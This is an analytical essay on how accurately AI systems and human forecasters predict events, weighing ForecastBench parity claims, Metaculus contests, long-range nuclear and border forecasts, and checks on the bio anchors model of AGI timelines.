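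Kučinskas and colleagues call the index strictly proper because a better Brier score always gives a better index. A reader questioned this, and is right when there is only one question. In that case the index is 100% minus the gap between forecast and outcome, a linear score that rewards forecasters for overstating their certainty. This incentive almost disappears over hundreds of questions, so it should matter little on ForecastBench.

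The best models' index had risen by 2.4 points in a year. Kučinskas and colleagues extended that trend and estimated that models would match superforecasters in May 2027, with a 95% range from April 2026 to May 2028. Members of the LEAP panel predicted when AI would beat the benchmark's superforecasters, and their median answers were 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

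### The claim of parity

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time. The figure was about 15% for two xAI entries and 14% for one from Google DeepMind.

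A test that finds no difference between two forecasters doesn't prove they are equal, and 14% is fairly weak support for parity. The institute acknowledges this in its caveats, noting that the margins of error overlap and describing the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. Those questions suit machines because a forecaster can do well on them by looking up a lot of data and working out how often something has happened before. Cassi had now also moved ahead on market questions, which the institute considers a better test in some ways because they often require judgement about unusual events.

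But its lead on market questions was only 0.0047 in Brier score, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's data. Detecting a gap that small would take about 14,000 questions, by the same calculation that gave 785 for a gap of 0.02, and only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved.

### The price in the prompt

ForecastBench supplies each market question with the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. The superforecasters saw this price too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." The price reflects the judgement of everyone who traded on the question, so a forecaster can do fairly well by copying it.

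Dominus calculated that, on market questions alone, submitting the supplied market price unchanged would have earned a Brier Index of 70.9 in August 2026, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi. Three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard did no better than copying the price. The institute also runs some simple models of its own twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. They scored 68.1 with the price, which is worse than copying it, and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than answering 50% every time.

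Dominus then tested whether each of 527 forecasters, almost all of them AI systems, had beaten the market. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Without the correction, about 13 would have passed the usual test for beating the market by luck, even if all 527 had only matched it. Dominus used a method that aims to keep false discoveries to 5% of all discoveries, which means that a single forecaster that stood out would need a p-value of about 0.0001. Cassi's was 0.004.

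Cassi and the superforecasters do pass without the correction. Dominus thinks it is fair to leave it out for them, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is convincing for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its human standard in 2024, but less so for Cassi, which attracted attention because it had scored well on largely the same questions.

The test was also harder to pass than Dominus's summary implies. Dominus refers to the price that forecasters received, but the test used the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and more accurate. The newer price has a Brier score 0.0076 better on average, which is nearly half of the superforecasters' 0.0173 lead over the newer price. Some systems may therefore have beaten the price they received and still failed the test. The institute told Dominus that the newer price is the appropriate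 standard for systems with tools and other aids.

### A human baseline from July 2024

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute, but several of its objections are reasonable. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared people who forecast once, in July 2024, with AI systems that keep improving. Those people worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers.

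The superforecasters and the AI systems answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their 57 questions and the market scored 0.1003, so the superforecasters led by 0.0173. The adjustment works if they would have had a similar lead over the market on the questions that AI systems answered later. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had an unusually easy mix of questions and found that correcting for the mix would change their score by only 0.0006. The institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time and plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

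The adjustment also makes it misleading to compare the published index across dates. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. The index fell because the institute adds the average difficulty of all the market questions back before calculating it, and that average had risen. The rise lowered everyone's index, so it doesn't explain how Cassi overtook the superforecasters.

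A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) pointed out that it compares one model with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than a typical member's forecast. This also favours the humans, so the typical superforecaster may have fallen behind the best AI systems before the median did.

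Good Judgment also doubts that market questions test judgement as much as the institute believes. Two of the institute's examples were whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record. Sports and climate databases help greatly with both.

The institute and Good Judgment had earlier disagreed about what superforecasters think of the benchmark. In February 2026 the institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group" about automated forecasting because they gave the earliest date for AI to win. Good Judgment objected that many of them had also explained why an early win wouldn't mean much. One superforecaster noted that so many systems were being tested that one would eventually succeed by chance. The institute's short summary mentioned that people debated the milestone's significance, but it left out these reasons, which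 appear in the full report. Superforecasters can expect an early win and still doubt its importance, so "bullish" describes their dates better than their opinion of AI.

### Bots against professionals

Metaculus runs a more up-to-date comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same new questions. It hides the professionals' forecasts so the bots can't copy them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for every season. A score of zero means the two teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals were more accurate.

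| Season | Bot team's score | Significant win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots showed no clear improvement in the first four seasons, then nearly closed the gap with the professionals. The best people still did better individually. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. The bots' team score depended on leaving out weak members. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding forecasters to a crowd doesn't help if most of them are much worse than the best.

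The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest, is open to a wider range of people. According to Hindustan Times, an AI won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Two people finished ahead of the best AI in the previous Cup. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

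The winner of a large contest is usually lucky as well as good, so three AI systems finishing in the top five is better evidence of skill than the victory. The Cup doesn't necessarily attract the world's best forecasters, and its questions resolve within about four months. It also rewards staying close to the right answer for as long as possible, which may help bots that can check the news at any hour. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such successes to "exhibition results" rather than stringent head-to-head contests.

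### Beating people and improving on a price

An AI system can match superforecasters without giving a trader any new information. According to Good Judgment's account, the *Financial Times* compared an AI system with the market and with superforecasters on American interest-rate decisions. The AI did as well as the market, but by its own explanation it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for one forecast, which would therefore have added little for someone who had already seen the market price.

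Betting against a market is a more direct test of whether a system adds information. The forecasting company FutureSearch bets on questions where its AI disagrees with prices on the prediction market Kalshi, and its $100,000 portfolio gained 6% between June and September. That could easily be luck. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, but this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and journalists report such results because they are extreme. They don't count the people whose AI systems lost money.

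A government ministry has different needs because it often asks questions that nobody is trading on. Superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars. An AI that matched people at that price would be valuable even if it never beat a market. Metaculus's comparison with professionals is more relevant here than ForecastBench's market questions, which come with a market price, though Metaculus's bots may still have found related prices online.

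Ministries also want to know what would happen if they adopted a policy, and AI systems have done worse on such conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute found accuracy dropped significantly on these questions, and that it is preparing a new test. There is even less evidence about how well AI systems forecast AI itself. In the spring of 2026, Metaculus compared bots with professionals on 99 questions from 17 categories, one of which was AI. That averages about six questions per category, too few to show whether the bots understand AI progress better than people do.

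## Whether short-run accuracy supports long-run claims

Many people follow short-run AI forecasts because they want to know whom to trust about the long run. Suppose a forecaster has predicted benchmark scores and company revenue well for three years, and now says that AGI will probably arrive by 2032, or that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100. Trusting those claims because of the record requires several assumptions. The record has to reflect skill, and a few dozen correlated questions are weak evidence of that. The skill has to last as the horizon lengthens from three years to ten or seventy-five, and it has to carry over from test scores to an event with no precedent. For the record to help anyone choose between long-run forecasts, skilled forecasters also have to give different answers from everyone else.

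### Accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the XPT's more accurate forecasters held different views about the long run. It sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' median estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The scores so far give no reason to trust people who worry about AI either more or less than people who don't.

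The study could easily have missed a modest relationship. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, and luck in the scores weakens their correlation with anything else. If a quarter of the variation in scores reflects lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as about 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, and the study would miss it about half the time. A true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3, and the study would almost certainly have detected it. The figure of a quarter is an assumption, but a reasonable one, since forecasters' ranks in the Good Judgment Project correlated at only about 0.4 between seasons with over 100 questions each.

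Combining all 38 questions into one score may also have hidden how well each person understood AI, because someone who expected fast progress everywhere gained on the AI questions and lost on hydrogen and carbon capture.

Even a clear correlation between short-run accuracy and long-run risk estimates would have been hard to interpret. A forecaster who always predicts that nothing unusual will happen would have scored well on the many questions about unlikely events, and would also put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 near zero. With enough such forecasters, accuracy and low risk estimates would be correlated even if nobody had any insight into the next 75 years.

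### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years later

Hardly anyone has scored the same people's forecasts over both short and long periods. The best attempt is a side project of Tetlock's study of political experts. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and conduct a test, and the 1997 group also estimated how likely various borders were to change. They spent about a minute on each country.

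To give the forecasters a fair chance, Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly and left out countries, such as Iceland, that were never going to build a nuclear weapon. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. "Specialists" had worked or published on the subject in question. The base-rate forecast uses the number of changes that happened, which was known only in hindsight.

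| Subject and horizon | No-change rule | Base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

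Errors grew as forecasts looked further ahead, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. This is partly because more changes happen in 25 years than in five. Measuring skill against the base rate adjusts for that difference. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' skill fell from about two thirds at ten years to about half at 25. On borders, both groups' skill was about a third at five and ten years, but only about a tenth at 25.

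Specialists were clearly better than other forecasters on nuclear weapons. In 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to test a weapon and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the other forecasters. According to *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, which discusses the same results, the specialists' advantage grew as the forecasts looked further ahead. Specialists had no advantage on borders at any horizon.

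The nuclear result, which seems to show that an early advantage lasts, depends on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists, which makes five cases. Four of these changes happened within ten years of the forecast, and the fifth, North Korea's 2006 test, came 18 years after the 1988 forecast. The horizons also overlap, so a forecaster who expected in 1997 that Pakistan would soon test a weapon got credit at 5, 10 and 25 years for one correct judgement. The 25-year scores therefore provide little evidence about whether anyone can foresee a change more than a decade away.

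Border changes are a better test of long-run accuracy, because four of the nine came after the tenth year. The error in border forecasts, measured by Brier score, doubled between ten and 25 years, and expertise didn't help. AGI is probably even harder to forecast, because nobody can estimate its base rate from similar cases. Tetlock and colleagues also warn that they asked easy questions in a calm period of history.

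### When skilled forecasters agree with everyone else

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Within | Nuclear specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

There was no nuclear war in the first 25 years, so the specialists have the better scores for that period. But the two groups gave nearly the same answers for 2047 and 2097, so knowing which group was more accurate doesn't change the estimate for either date. The early scores also depend on the absence of war, which may have been luck. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have had the worse logarithmic score, 3.21 against the other group's 2.63.

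The forecasts can be compared in another way, by checking whether each group's numbers fit together. If the risk is f in each period and the periods are independent, the risk over T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T

The specialists put the risk at 11% over 25 years. If the risk is constant, that implies 37% over a century (1 − 0.89⁴), and their average answer was 40%. The others put the 25-year risk at 18%, which implies 55% over a century, but they answered 42%. This mismatch doesn't prove an error, because a forecaster may believe that the risk will fall. Still, on the nuclear-weapons questions, the more accurate specialists also came closer to this formula than other people did, so consistency is a useful check when outcomes are decades away.

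The XPT's superforecasters failed a simpler check of this kind. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, reports that in a survey after the tournament they gave a 3.75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only 3% for the same event before 2100. The experts gave 16% and 10%. The later deadline includes the earlier one, so its probability can't be lower. The mistake suggests that the forecasters hadn't thought hard about either number, though it doesn't show which one is wrong.

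### Checking the inputs before the date arrives

Forecasts that come from a model can also be tested early, because some of the model's inputs can be checked long before the date it predicts. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a model of when AI capable of transforming the economy would arrive, known as "biological anchors". It first estimated how much computation training such a system would take, by analogy with biological anchors such as the human brain. One of the more extreme anchors was all the computation in all animal brains throughout evolution, about 10^45 operations, compared with 10^23 for training GPT-3. The model then used trends in spending, hardware prices and the efficiency of algorithms to estimate when a company could afford the computation needed. Cotra's median date was 2050.

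In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander compares these trends with later data. He draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, which used Epoch AI's figures to grade Tom Davidson's later version of the model. Spending and hardware prices were close to the forecast, which is impressive given how much companies have since spent on data centres. The forecast for algorithms was badly wrong. Cotra assumed they would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the estimate for 2020–2025 is 200%.

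| Growth per year | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | × 2.8 | × 3.6 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | × 1.3 | × 3.0 |
| Combined | × 3.6 | × 10.7 |

The 2.8 is the combined forecast divided by 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that multiply, algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap in the bottom row. Much of the rest comes from longer training runs, which the model did not include.

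A wrong growth rate distorts a long-run forecast far more than a wrong starting value, because the error compounds. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* discusses the idea that people can multiply several rough guesses, such as those needed to estimate the number of car dealerships in the United States, and usually land within a factor of ten. A single guess that is 2.3 times too low makes the answer 2.3 times too low. But if algorithms improve 2.3 times as much as expected every year, the forecast is off by a factor of more than 4,000 after ten years. Growing by twelve powers of ten takes about 22 years at the forecast rate and 12 at the later estimate.

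Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress, partly because she expected general abilities to improve more slowly than performance on a narrow, well-defined task. Later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like the one in that study.

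When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's version, the date moved to 2030. Hadshar had earlier put the XPT superforecasters' forecasts into Cotra's model and got about 2090. The superforecasters expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did, but they expected spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years, while she expected it to double every 2.5 years. They also predicted that the most expensive run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, but by Epoch AI's estimates a run had already cost more than that by 2023. That error was a good reason to doubt the 2090 date decades before the date itself could be checked.

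Input checks can reveal errors early, but they can't confirm the final date. Nobody can measure how much computation AGI will need until somebody builds it, so the recalculated date of 2030 still depends on Cotra's guesses about that amount. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander relayed a reader's objection to one of these guesses. Cotra estimated how much less efficient machine learning was than the brain partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. The reader pointed out that these comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, whatever the state of AI.

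The corrected input is also uncertain. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* gives a far higher estimate for a related quantity, how fast the compute needed to match existing AI capabilities falls. When Alexander writes that the model's conclusion was twenty years too late, he is comparing it with what people expect now. AGI hasn't arrived, so neither the 2030 date nor the 2050 date has been tested against events.

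### What revisions can reveal

A forecaster's changes of mind are also evidence. If she expects to raise her probability next year, she already has a reason to raise it today, so her current probability should equal the average of the ones she might hold later. For example, if she gives AGI by 2040 a 30% chance and thinks there is an even chance that next year's news will raise this to 50%, she should expect the news to lower it to 10% otherwise. If her forecasts keep moving in one direction over a long period, she has probably been reacting too slowly to news.

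AGI forecasts have mostly moved earlier. Cotra changed her median from 2050 to 2040 within two years of publishing her model. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus's forecasts for AGI went from about 50 years away to about five, and the dates in AI Impacts' surveys moved earlier in every round. *AI 2027*'s medians have moved both later and earlier since the scenario was published. Sarma and colleagues think the shift across independent methods strengthens the case for earlier dates. But surveys, Metaculus and models based on computing power are less independent than that suggests, because forecasters use one another's numbers and all of them saw ChatGPT.

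Median dates are also poorly suited to this test. If AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, even a perfect forecaster's median moves a year later with each year that passes without it. The rule about average revisions applies to the probability of AGI by a fixed date, such as 2040, but most public records track only the median.

Even with the right numbers, a few revisions are weak evidence. If upward and downward moves are equally likely, three in a row will go the same way a quarter of the time, and the chance falls below 5% only at six in a row. The two directions also needn't be equally likely. A well-calibrated forecast of an earthquake before 2040 will fall a little in every quiet year and jump if the earthquake comes, so most of its revisions will be downward. Part of the drift in Metaculus's forecasts also comes from changes in who is forecasting.

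A forecaster who revises both up and down may still be overreacting to news. If a well-calibrated forecaster starts at probability p, the squared changes in the forecast, through the final move to 0 or 1, should add up on average to p(1 − p). Starting at 30%, that is 0.21. Someone who moves by ten percentage points each month adds 0.01 a month and passes 0.21 in under two years, which would be suspicious if the deadline were still far away. Anyone could run this test on *AI 2027* if it published a regular series of probabilities for one fixed date.

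### No resolved forecast of AGI

Sarma and colleagues argue that nobody knows how well calibrated anyone is about AGI, because it is a one-time event that hasn't happened. A forecaster may be well calibrated on whether AI will pass 90% on a benchmark by a given year but badly calibrated on when it will match people in general. They also write that there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers, who know the subject, and how much to give superforecasters, who know how to forecast. AGI's arrival would show whose forecast was closest, but not who was well calibrated, because measuring calibration requires many outcomes.

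The usual reply is that people who disagree about AGI also disagree about what will happen sooner. Suppose one theory of AI progress gives a milestone a 60% chance of being reached by 2028 and a rival theory gives it 15%. Reaching it by then would favour the first theory by 4 to 1, and missing it would favour the second by 85 to 40, or about 2 to 1. Either result would be useful evidence even if nobody had forecast AGI correctly before.

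Sarma and colleagues accept part of this. They think that trends in computing power, investment and the returns from larger models are informative, and they suggest milestones that should make planners reconsider, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own. But some trends last partly because people plan around them. Gordon Moore called Moore's law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because chip makers knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with it. Forecasts based on such a trend can be accurate for decades and then fail when companies can no longer afford to follow it.

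The milestones must also be ones the theories disagree about. As Sarma and colleagues point out, people who think current methods will lead to AGI and people who think they will stall both expect benchmark scores to keep rising. Another record score is therefore weak evidence for either side, however accurately someone predicted it. Success on unfamiliar kinds of problem would be more informative, but researchers can't yet reliably distinguish it from skilful imitation of the training data.

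Milestones are even less useful for estimating the probability of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about this. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds most. In odds, the two estimates differ by a factor of about 208. If each milestone were twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one, it would take nearly eight independent milestones, all reached, to move a sceptic from 0.12% to 20%. Faster progress alone may be even less informative, because a sceptic can expect powerful AI soon and still think that people will keep it under control.
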